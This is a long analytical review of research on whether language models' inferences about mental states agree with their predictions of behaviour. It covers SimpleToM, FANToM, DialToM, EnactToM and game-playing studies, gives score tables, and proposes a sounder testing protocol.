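On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 1.5 percentage points away from those its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's were 1.9 points away. Other models did worse, especially when the prompts used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. On the hardest kind of question, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap rose from 0.38 to 0.80 in log-odds when words replaced numbers. (Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.) Stories about John and Alex contain no probabilities, so they are more like the prompts that used words, which were harder.

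*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports less consistency across separate conversations. The researchers asked models about future events and looked for answers that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit, which is possible whenever a set of probabilities breaks the basic rules of probability. When they asked each question in a new chat, they found exploitable answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked everything in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10%. The two studies are compatible because Potash's prompts contain all the evidence the model needs, while forecasts depend on whatever the model happens to recall each time. The betting test also counts small errors that hardly affect Potash's averages, since a bettor can exploit a discrepancy of any size.

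Longer reasoning does not seem to make models more consistent. Potash's two most consistent models wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones wrote between 4,400 and 7,200. A model's answers also did not become more consistent when a rewording of the same question led it to reason for longer.

None of these studies is about minds, so good results don't show that a model has a theory of mind. But they make it less likely that a leading model would fail the Bayesian check just because it can't handle probabilities. That explanation is more plausible for GPT-4o, an older model that answered without reasoning.

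### A protocol for a sounder test

A better test could keep Muchovej and colleagues' small worlds but change most of the rest of the design. The small worlds are useful because the full list of situations makes it possible to calculate the ceilings.

1. Measure the model's priors. Before mentioning any action, ask how likely John is to have each set of desires, and how likely he is to believe each thing about the containers given what they really hold. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, take both the priors and the likelihoods (here, the action predictions) from the model under test, as this step requires.

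2. Use one method for every question. List all the possible answers, label each with a single letter, and have the model choose one or give a probability for each. With "likes only apples", "likes only oranges" and "likes both" as the options, no answer depends on an earlier field, no word splits into several tokens, and no answer falls outside the forward model. Ask each question in a new conversation, and shuffle the options in case the model favours a letter.

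3. Calculate the ceiling and the score for ignoring the action from the model's own predictions, and publish them beside its validity score. Report how many answers went unscored and why. For the Bayesian check, analyse separately the actions that the model considers unlikely whatever the person's mental state.

4. Ask each question in at least three wordings. This shows whether a disagreement is noise or persists. In Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After Potash subtracted the variation between wordings, GLM's was 0.11, which could be chance, and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

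5. Repeat some questions word for word. If two runs of the inverted predictions correlate at 0.8 and two runs of the direct inferences at 0.7, even a perfectly consistent model can be expected to reach only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.7). Li and colleagues used repeats to show the opposite for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its errors were about five times as large as its variation from one run to the next could explain.

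6. Report the average size of the disagreement in addition to the correlation, since a model that always moves half as far as it should can still have a high correlation.

7. Change the forward model, for instance by adding that John enjoys walking, and see whether the inferences follow. Some prompts should also describe interventions, such as a friend telling John which container to use. Potash included questions of this kind about charging batteries, and the models got nearly all of them right.

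8. Add matching questions that don't involve minds, such as which of three faults would make a pump lose pressure. If a model is consistent about pumps and inconsistent about John, the trouble is more likely to lie in how it reasons about people.

9. Give the same questions to people, since these worlds still have no human baseline.

10. Test several current models from different companies, with and without reasoning where they allow both. Older models such as GPT-4o should be included where they are still available, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better model or from a better test.

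## Asking about the mind and the behaviour in the same scenario

Muchovej and colleagues asked 954 questions about two situations. Most other researchers ask two or three questions about each of many situations. In these tests, a model reads a story, then answers one question about what a character knows or believes and another about what the character will do. For example, if the model answers that Mara thinks the near cafe is closed, it should also predict that she will walk past it.

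Psychologists call the ability to name a mental state when asked *explicit* theory of mind, and the ability to use it to predict or judge behaviour *applied* theory of mind. People can show the first without the second. The psychologist Ian Apperly distinguishes inferring someone's perspective from using it, and points to a laboratory task in which an adult follows instructions from a "director" who can't see some of the objects the adult can see. Adults often reach for an object the director can't see.

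In most of these paired tests, the model infers the mental state from the situation rather than an action. It never has to invert its forward model, so the tests can't replace the Bayesian check. They are closer to the validity check, because they can show whether the behaviour a model predicts follows from the mental state it names.

### Two tests from 2023

In BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023, something suddenly changes and a character either notices or doesn't. In one story, Cheng is showing a documentary on a projector and does not notice a power cut. The questions run in both directions. Some ask what the character believes or will do, and others give the action and ask for the belief behind it, which makes BigToM closer to a test of consistency than most of its successors. However, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, object that the stories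 state outright who sees what, so a model could answer by looking for words like "notices". They also find some of the stories unrealistic. (It is hard to miss a power cut while using a projector.)

FANToM, also from 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave. While someone is away, the others share a piece of information, and the model has to work out who knows it. Kim (2023), who led the project, explains in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that each piece of information comes with six linked questions. They ask what a character believes, who could answer a question about the information, and who has access to it, each in two formats. All six depend on knowing who was present. The researchers tested 13 models and also counted how often each one got every linked question right. All of them scored much lower on that measure.

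Random errors alone would cause some of that drop. A model that gets each of six questions right 80% of the time, and errs at random, will get all six right only 26% of the time. If its errors all fell on the same conversations, it would still get all six right 80% of the time. But random errors don't explain all of Kim's results. When models listed the people who knew something, they mostly erred by including people who didn't. When they answered yes or no about one person at a time, they were more likely than in the lists to miss someone who did. A model with a single record of who knows what should make the same kinds of mistake in both formats.

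After training on FANToM, a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, improved a lot on each kind of question, but its answers did not become coherent across them. FANToM's linked questions are all about who knows what, so it can't show whether a model's predictions about behaviour fit its answers about minds.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

SimpleToM was the first large test to ask about awareness, behaviour and judgment in the same story. It has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a tin of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

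- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The other stories are about things like hidden faults in second-hand goods, locked phones and the contents of other people's bags. None of them states that the main character is unaware of the problem, so the model has to infer this from everyday knowledge, for example that nobody can see through a Pringles tin.

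GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept those that none of three annotators objected to. The annotators checked that the main character was unlikely to notice the problem, and that each of the two possible actions made sense for only one state of knowledge. They had passed a qualifying test that 81 of 100 applicants failed.

The researchers tested 21 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of them, with a margin of error of at most three points. Guessing would score 50%.

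| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

All but the oldest of these models nearly always answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But about half the time, GPT-4o predicts that someone in her position will act as if they knew, and when the person acts unaware instead, it usually calls their behaviour unreasonable.

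The last four models in the table reason before they answer, and on average they do better on judgment than the others. But among OpenAI's models, o1-preview (September 2024) predicted behaviour much better than the later o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Setting o1 to reason for longer raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 points.

For a human baseline, Gu and colleagues had crowdworkers answer three questions about each of 50 stories, five from each of ten kinds. People did well on all three kinds of question, and their accuracy fell much less than the models' between awareness and judgment. With 50 questions of each kind, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain a gap like GPT-4o's. We should expect people to do well on awareness and behaviour, because annotators had already removed any story where they disagreed with the intended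 answers to those questions. The annotators had not rated the judgments, so the human result for those is more informative.

### Counting mismatches story by story

The gap between a model's accuracy on questions about mental states and its accuracy on questions about behaviour doesn't usually show how often the model contradicts itself. A model that answers half of each correctly has no gap, but its two answers could be consistent in every story or in none.

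When a model is more accurate about awareness than about behaviour, the difference is the minimum share of stories in which its two answers are inconsistent. GPT-4o is right about awareness in 95.6% of stories and about behaviour in 49.5%. Even if it was right about awareness in every story where it predicted the behaviour correctly, in another 46.1% of stories it answered that the character didn't know about the problem but predicted that they would act on it. The corresponding minimum is 34% for GPT-5, 24% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12% for o1-preview. These rates are high, given that the annotators chose the stories because unaware people would not behave that way.

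The two answers can fail to match far more often than a small gap in accuracy suggests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right about behaviour in 38.5% of stories and about judgment in 54.6%, a difference of 16 points. When Gu and colleagues compared its answers story by story, they found that it predicted the wrong behaviour but gave the right judgment in 33% of stories and did the reverse in 17%, so the two answers failed to match half the time. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect 34% (0.615 × 0.546) and 17% (0.385 × 0.454). Knowing what the model predicted Mary would do therefore barely helps us predict whether it would call her behaviour reasonable.

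The researchers give such a count only for this model, but they have published every model's answers, so anyone could do the same count for the rest.

A model can predict that Mary will pay for the crisps and call this unreasonable without contradicting itself, since people often do unreasonable things. It might be applying a stricter standard for how carefully shoppers should inspect their food, or interpreting "reasonable" to mean that things turned out well. The forward model only has to predict what Mary will do, so the behaviour question is better evidence about consistency than the judgment question, even though the judgment scores are more striking.

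The official judgments are also sometimes debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a colleague invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The colleague expects him to accept enthusiastically, and the official judgment is that this expectation is reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that nobody should take a colleague's enthusiasm for granted, and some people would agree. Still, the researchers tried several other wordings of the question on three models, and no model scored above 30% with any wording.

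### Why models score worse than guessing

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. Something must be leading these models to the wrong answer.

The models may be treating the characters as knowing whatever the story has told the reader. A model that did this every time would answer that Mary knows about the mould, that she will report it, and that paying was unreasonable. It would score 0% on all three questions, though its answers would be consistent with each other. GPT-3.5 comes closest to this pattern. The stronger models seem to avoid the mistake when asked about awareness, but they still make it when asked about something else.

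GPT-4o's written reasoning shows this happening in one story. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. The model was asked whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. It reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" there was a snake, and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked directly whether the neighbour knew about the snake, it correctly answered no.

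The wording of the options may also mislead models. "Report the moldy chips" repeats the most unusual detail in Mary's story, but "pay for the chips" doesn't. A model that favours options repeating details from the story would do worse than chance, even if it attributed no knowledge to Mary. FANToM deliberately includes wrong answers that share more words with the conversation than the right answers do.

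SimpleToM can't easily separate these explanations, because the correct answer to each type of question is the same in every story. The character is always unaware, acts accordingly, and is reasonable to do so. A model that tends to answer "no" to any question about awareness would therefore score well on those questions whether or not it understood the story. This probably happened with the smallest model in the study, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 91.8% on awareness, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%.

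Pairing each story with a version in which the character knows the hidden fact would show whether a model's answers depend on the character's knowledge at all. For example, if the crisps came in a clear bag and Mary saw the mould, all three answers should change. Gu and colleagues left out such stories because a model can answer them without considering what the character knows, which is a good reason not to use them alone. BigToM includes stories of both kinds.

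Performance also varies between kinds of story, which suggests that models' predictions depend on more than what the character knows. Models predict behaviour best in stories where someone sells a health product while hiding its faults. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to health and drug topics. But in their example of such a story, a sports therapist "knows" that a cream contains a banned substance and promotes it to an athlete anyway. The word "knows" may itself prompt the model to consider who doesn't know about the substance.

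### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers. In the most interesting experiment, they put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgment. The table compares this reminder with two instructions to reason before answering. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for behaviour, then for judgment.

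| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder, and think about who is aware of what | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

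The reminder is the closest the study comes to a validity check, because it has the model predict behaviour from its own inference about the mental state. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts the right behaviour 96.9% of the time, up from 67.0%. So it can tell that Mary is unaware, and it can predict what an unaware person will do, but in about three stories out of ten it doesn't combine the two without the reminder. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B improve too, each by more than 30 percentage points.

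However, the reminder both supplies the answer about awareness and hints that awareness matters. The third row of the table suggests that the hint accounts for most of the improvement. Models that were only told to think about who is aware of what had to work out the answer themselves, and they predicted behaviour about as well as those given the reminder. The general instruction to think step by step helped much less, and it didn't help Llama at all. Prompting these models to consider what Mary knows apparently helps more than giving them extra time to reason.

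Judgment is harder to improve. With the reminder alone, Llama-3.1-405B still calls the behaviour unreasonable in about three-quarters of stories, and Llama-3.1-8B's score falls from 54.6% to 27.2%. With both kinds of help, all three models in the table reach at least 90%, so probably few of the official answers are wrong. But we learn little from this about how the models behave in ordinary use, where nobody tells them which mental state to consider.

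### How far training can close the gap

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether models can't apply what they infer, or can but don't. They tested three small open models on SimpleToM with several kinds of help.

The simplest method was the reminder. The second was to show the model one worked example, a behaviour question from a related story with its correct answer. The third was test-time training, in which the researchers attached a small set of adjustable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers, trained those weights on the same example for three steps, asked the new question, and then reset the weights. The table again gives the scores for behaviour, then for judgment.

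| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| One worked example | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

For Llama, the reminder improves behaviour prediction by 34 points, and training adds 6.5 more. Even then, the model answers that the character is unaware in 99.8% of stories but predicts the matching behaviour in only 69.7%, so its answers conflict in at least 30%.

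The worked example helped Llama predict behaviour slightly more than the reminder did, but it made the model's judgments worse. Qwen's judgments also got worse, dropping from 74.0% to 45.4%. If the example had taught the models that people act on what they know, their judgments should have improved along with their predictions. It may have taught them something narrower, such as to choose the option in which the character acts as if the hidden problem didn't exist, which is always the right answer to SimpleToM's behaviour question. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this sort of effect in a related experiment that used examples from other kinds of story.

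GPT-oss-20B answered every awareness question correctly but only 3.1% of the judgment questions. So for nearly every story, it answered that the character didn't know about the problem but was unreasonable not to act on it.

Some of these scores differ greatly from the ones that Gu and colleagues found for the same models.

| Model and study | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
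| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

Differences in scoring may explain much of this. Gu and colleagues had the model answer with an option's letter. Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each option and took the more probable one. That method tends to favour shorter options, because every extra word lowers the total probability, and "reasonable" is shorter than "not reasonable". This might have helped Qwen, but Llama's judgment score moved the other way, so option length can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, the size of the gap depends on both the model and the method. Qwen's gap between awareness and judgment is 53 points by one method and 9 points by the other.

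The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, Saxena and colleagues found gaps from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. But DynToM's applied questions are about how a character's belief or feeling changes over the scenes, and OpenToM's questions are about such things as whether a basket has become less full from someone's point of view. Neither kind requires the model to predict behaviour, so these results are weak evidence about whether the gap in SimpleToM is typical.

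### Predicting a conversation from a mental state alone

When a model can read the whole story, it may predict behaviour without considering the character's mind. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *DialToM* by removing the story. They use real conversations from counselling sessions, emotional support chats, and an experiment in which one person persuades another to give to charity.

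In the inference task, the model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the forecasting task, it sees only a profile of six such descriptions and chooses which of four continuations of the conversation fits the profile. In earlier tests, the model could still see the conversation when predicting behaviour. One of them, RecToM (Mengfan Li, Xuanhua Shi and Yang Deng, 2026), uses conversations in which one person recommends things to another. According to Yadav and colleagues, leading models also inferred mental states better than they predicted behaviour on RecToM.

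Most of the 14 models did very well at inference and very poorly at forecasting. The table gives results for the counselling sessions. The last column shows scores after the researchers replaced the wrong continuations with passages from unrelated conversations. They did not report this score for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Inference | Forecasting | Forecasting with unrelated wrong options |
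|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 61.1 | 5.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 5.9 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7 | 10.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 14.7 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 38.2 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7 | 83.1 | – |

Nine of the 14 models scored below 25% on all three kinds of conversation, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro can use mental states to predict what people will do, but that most models can't.

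Here too, scores this far below chance suggest that something is misleading the models, and a likely cause is how the researchers made the options. GPT-4o wrote the profile and the three wrong continuations, while the right one comes from the real conversation. Real people often go off topic or keep their feelings to themselves. A model that chooses by how plainly a continuation expresses the profile could easily pick one of GPT-4o's.

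Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, the researchers gave three models the conversation as well as the profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B 15.8%. The researchers take this as proof that GPT-5 and Mistral lack the necessary reasoning. But it would be odd for a model as capable as GPT-5 to do worse than chance at continuing a conversation it has just read, unless something else made the wrong options attractive.

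In the other experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the profiles to contradict the conversation, and the researchers added "none of the above" as a fifth option. On samples of 100 items of each kind, Mistral 24B chose this option 81% to 98% of the time with the rewritten profiles, where it was the correct answer, and at most 1% of the time with the original profiles, where it was incorrect. So Mistral's answers clearly depend on the profile, even though it almost never picks the right continuation. It seems able to tell when a profile fits none of the options, but to have trouble when several fit fairly well.

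### Whether the forecasting items have clear answers

The researchers' main evidence that the items are fair comes from two experts, who each answered the same 20 forecasting questions about counselling. A professional counsellor got all of them right, while one of the study's authors got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The counsellor's result shows that someone can answer these items from the profile alone. But 20 items is a small sample (for a score of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%), and none came from the other two kinds of conversation. The answers also can't be as unambiguous as Yadav and colleagues suggest, since the author who took the test is an experienced rater of such conversations and missed one in five.

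Professional checkers found the items difficult too. The researchers kept an average of 54.3% of the forecasting items they checked, compared with 83% of the inference items. For counselling, the only area where they tested experts, they kept 34%. The checkers were worse at recognising the right continuation (scoring 0.24 to 0.37, where 1 is the best score) than at recognising the wrong ones (0.57 to 0.92). The researchers argue that strict filtering leaves only clear items. It should leave clearer ones, but a process that rejects nearly half of its material may still let some doubtful items through.

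Ordinary people also did surprisingly badly on the *inference* task. They scored between 24% and 32%, about what guessing would produce, while most models scored above 80%. But they weren't guessing, because people who got the same item wrong nearly always chose the same wrong option. The wrong options may be very convincing, as the researchers believe. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o also wrote the official answers, and other language models may agree with it about a stranger's feelings more often than people do. However, the professional checkers agreed with each other about most of these items, which counts against the idea that the official answers are arbitrary.

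None of this explains away Gemini 3 Pro's result, since it faced the same options as the other models and usually chose the right one. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 50 pairs of reasoning traces without being told which model had written each. On a scale of 0 to 2 for checking the chosen option against the whole profile, it scored Gemini 3 Pro at 1.44 and GPT-5 at 0.86. GPT-5 tended to stop at the first option with a matching theme.

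The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning to Mistral 24B, whose score rose from 5.9% to 60.0%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7.0%. The researchers had removed the option letters from the reasoning, but it often described the winning continuation in detail, so Mistral could still have chosen the option that matched the description. The large gain therefore may not show that a weaker model can adopt a better method.

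DialToM is also limited as a test of consistency because it gives every model the official profile, regardless of what the model would have inferred. Yadav and colleagues chose this so that a bad inference wouldn't spoil the forecast, which makes sense for measuring forecasting alone. But a wrong forecast may then not conflict with anything the model inferred. Giving each model the profile it chose in the inference task, as Gu and colleagues did with their reminder, would show whether its predictions follow from its own inferences.

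These results need updating. GPT-5 is the newest model in the SimpleToM study, and Saxena and colleagues tested nothing larger than 20 billion parameters. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested only in the "none of the above" experiment, where it chose that option at least 93% of the time when it was right and at most 4% of the time when it was wrong. New SimpleToM scores will need some caution, because the stories and answers are public and newer models may have been trained on them. New stories in which the character sometimes does know about the problem would reduce that risk. They would also show whether a model had merely learned to always predict what an unaware character would do, such as Mary paying.

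## Whether models act on the beliefs they report

In the tests described so far, a model reads about someone and answers questions about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls such tasks "spectatorial", because the test-taker predicts the outcome of a situation without being part of it. Researchers have also made models take part, by having them play games, run errands with teammates or place bets. This gives another way to check consistency, since a model that expects its opponent to play rock should play paper.

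Such a choice is consistent with a belief if, given that belief, no other action has a higher expected payoff. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) applies this rule even when a model gives rough likelihoods for several possible moves. Suppose a model thinks its opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and that a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Playing paper has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors, so paper is the only consistent choice. As with predictions and inferences, an action can be consistent with a belief that is wrong.

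### Predicting rock and not playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. They measure the literal kind by how far a model's predictions are from the other player's actual moves. In their experiments, this is simply the percentage it gets wrong. They measure the functional kind by regret, which for a game of T rounds is

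(r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*_T − r_T)

Here r is the reward the model received in each round, and r\* is the reward the best possible strategy against that opponent would have received. The paper also calculates the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the model's regret is much higher than this player's, the model isn't using its predictions.

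In the simplest game, the opponent makes the same move in all 100 rounds. If that move is rock, playing paper every time scores 100. A player who chooses evenly among the three moves wins, draws and loses about equally often and scores about 0, so its regret is about 1 per round. The table shows regret per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
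|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's move almost every time but played about as well as someone choosing at random. Choosing at random with equal probability is the safest way to start against an opponent who might exploit a pattern, but a player who is sure the opponent will play rock has no reason to keep choosing at random.

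It is less clear that the models had a belief about the opponent. The researchers got the predictions by having the models continue a record of past moves, and a model can continue "rock, rock, rock" with another "rock" without considering the opponent. When they asked Mixtral for the same prediction as a question, it was right only 59.6% of the time, and when they also had it reason first, that fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would produce.

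Riemer and colleagues also tried something like the reminder in SimpleToM, by putting the model's prediction into the prompt before it chose a move. Mixtral did no better, with a regret of 0.643. When they told Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.238, about three times that of the simple learning program. Asking it to maximise its reward and removing the table of payoffs brought this down to 0.103. A model of this kind can surely state that paper beats rock, so the long prompt was probably part of the problem.

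The last model in the table, which reasons before it answers, has the opposite problem. It won almost every round but often failed to predict its opponent's move. This is possible because a player can win this game by repeating whatever has been winning, without thinking about the opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind, as they define it, doesn't require modeling anyone's mind. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has beliefs about its opponent. The model's success also didn't carry over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that reacted to its moves. It predicted 88.9% of moves correctly there, but its regret was 4.789 per round, when following its predictions would have given 0.945.

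### Teammates who know different things

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives models 300 harder tasks, set in a simulated house. In each task, a team of agents, usually two or three, has to open, close or move certain objects. Each agent knows things the others don't, can't enter some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if everything is in the right state at the end. The researchers then ask the agents about one another's knowledge, for instance what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

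In one task, a picture frame has to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only one agent knows this, and it isn't allowed into the kitchen. It spends 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a teammate guesses cabinet 40 and asks the third agent to put the frame there. The agent that knows the right cabinet doesn't name it until the task is almost over.

Seven models took the test. On the hard tasks they averaged 45.0% on the questions about knowledge, but no model completed any task in all three attempts. The models completed only 3% to 8% of single attempts, and at that rate three successes in a row would be very rare, so the averages are more informative. The table gives them as percentages for the four models that finished all their runs.

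| Model | Standard tasks completed | Questions answered, standard | Hard tasks completed | Questions answered, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The results on the hard tasks fit this conclusion, but both Gemini models completed the standard tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The gap on the hard tasks may come partly from how the researchers made them. A program wrote new tasks using examples from the existing pool, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that models had failed to complete. This would tend to lower completion rates, but not necessarily scores on the questions.

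Another problem is that an agent answers the questions after the task has ended, when it may have learned from messages or mistakes what its teammates didn't know. The agent that kept quiet about cabinet 43 could have answered correctly at the end without having considered its teammates' ignorance when it needed to. To show that a model fails to act on a belief, researchers would have to ask about the belief just before the model acts.

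The failures probably don't come from trouble with finding rooms or picking things up, because the researchers checked before accepting each task that agents could complete it when they all had full information. The researchers also read 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. But in eight of those 37, an agent did what was needed and failed to tell a teammate. Success depends only on the state of the house, so the missing message can't by itself explain why those tasks failed.

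### Asking, telling and passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) uses a simpler game to test models' beliefs about themselves as well as about others. The model and its teammate B play against C and D. The model reads about people putting objects into a bag, a box and a basket, moving them around, and going in and out of the room. It then learns that someone, say B, must name what is in the box. A correct answer earns B's team a point. Before B answers, the model can give up half a point to tell or ask another player something, or it can pass and lose nothing. If B was outside when C swapped the apple for a brick, the model should tell B, but it should pass if B saw the swap.

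Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. The people did well on every part of the game. When the models had to answer immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. More recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising what they themselves didn't know. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every part of the game, including recognising their own ignorance.

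In a typical failure, C puts an apple in the box, and the model's character leaves while the other players stay behind. The model itself will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have moved the apple, so the intended action is to ask B. GPT-5 without reasoning passes instead of asking, but with reasoning it considers that the others could have moved things, and asks.

Passing may be reasonable here. Asking guarantees a net gain of half a point (one point minus a half-point deduction), while passing gains a full point if the apple is still there, so a player who thinks there is a 70% chance of that should pass. But Ackerman also asked some of the more capable models directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container, and they were wrong about that too.

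| What the model has to judge | Correct actions | Correct answers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Whether it knows itself | 53.2% | 61.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 took the right action in 50% of the cases about its own knowledge and gave the right answer in 52.5%. A player that always thought it knew, and so always passed, would score 50% on both measures. The model's words and actions therefore seem to agree, although both are wrong in about half the cases.

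Two other accuracy figures for the same models cover different cases, so the gap between them isn't clear evidence that models fail to act on what they know about a teammate, B. When B had a false belief, the models stated that belief correctly 99.7% of the time. They were right only 64.3% of the time when they had to tell B the truth if B's belief was false and pass if it was true. Models that answer at once tend to tell B the truth whatever B believes, which is right when B's belief is false. They lose points mainly when B already believes the truth, and the 99.7% figure excludes those cases.

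Ackerman got better evidence by replacing the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. Scores on this task rose from 64.3% to 97.4%, and scores on the models' own knowledge rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. So these models can choose the right action when given the relevant beliefs. Most of the weakest models didn't improve, even though they could answer a basic comprehension question about the list. At least part of their difficulty seems to be in choosing actions based on beliefs.

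### Describing a character and playing one

Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of human participants, giving a model a persona to play in an experiment. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines whether what a model says about such people predicts what it does when it plays them.

One study used the Trust Game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to another player. The amount is tripled, and the recipient chooses how much to return. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) played the sender, using 50 personas with details such as age, education and personality. Separately, the models ranked groups of people, such as age groups, by how trusting they would be or how much they would send. For each of nine attributes, the researchers correlated this ranking with the average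 amounts the model's personas sent.

| How the researchers asked for the beliefs | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| About trust, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| About dollars sent, after explaining the game | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

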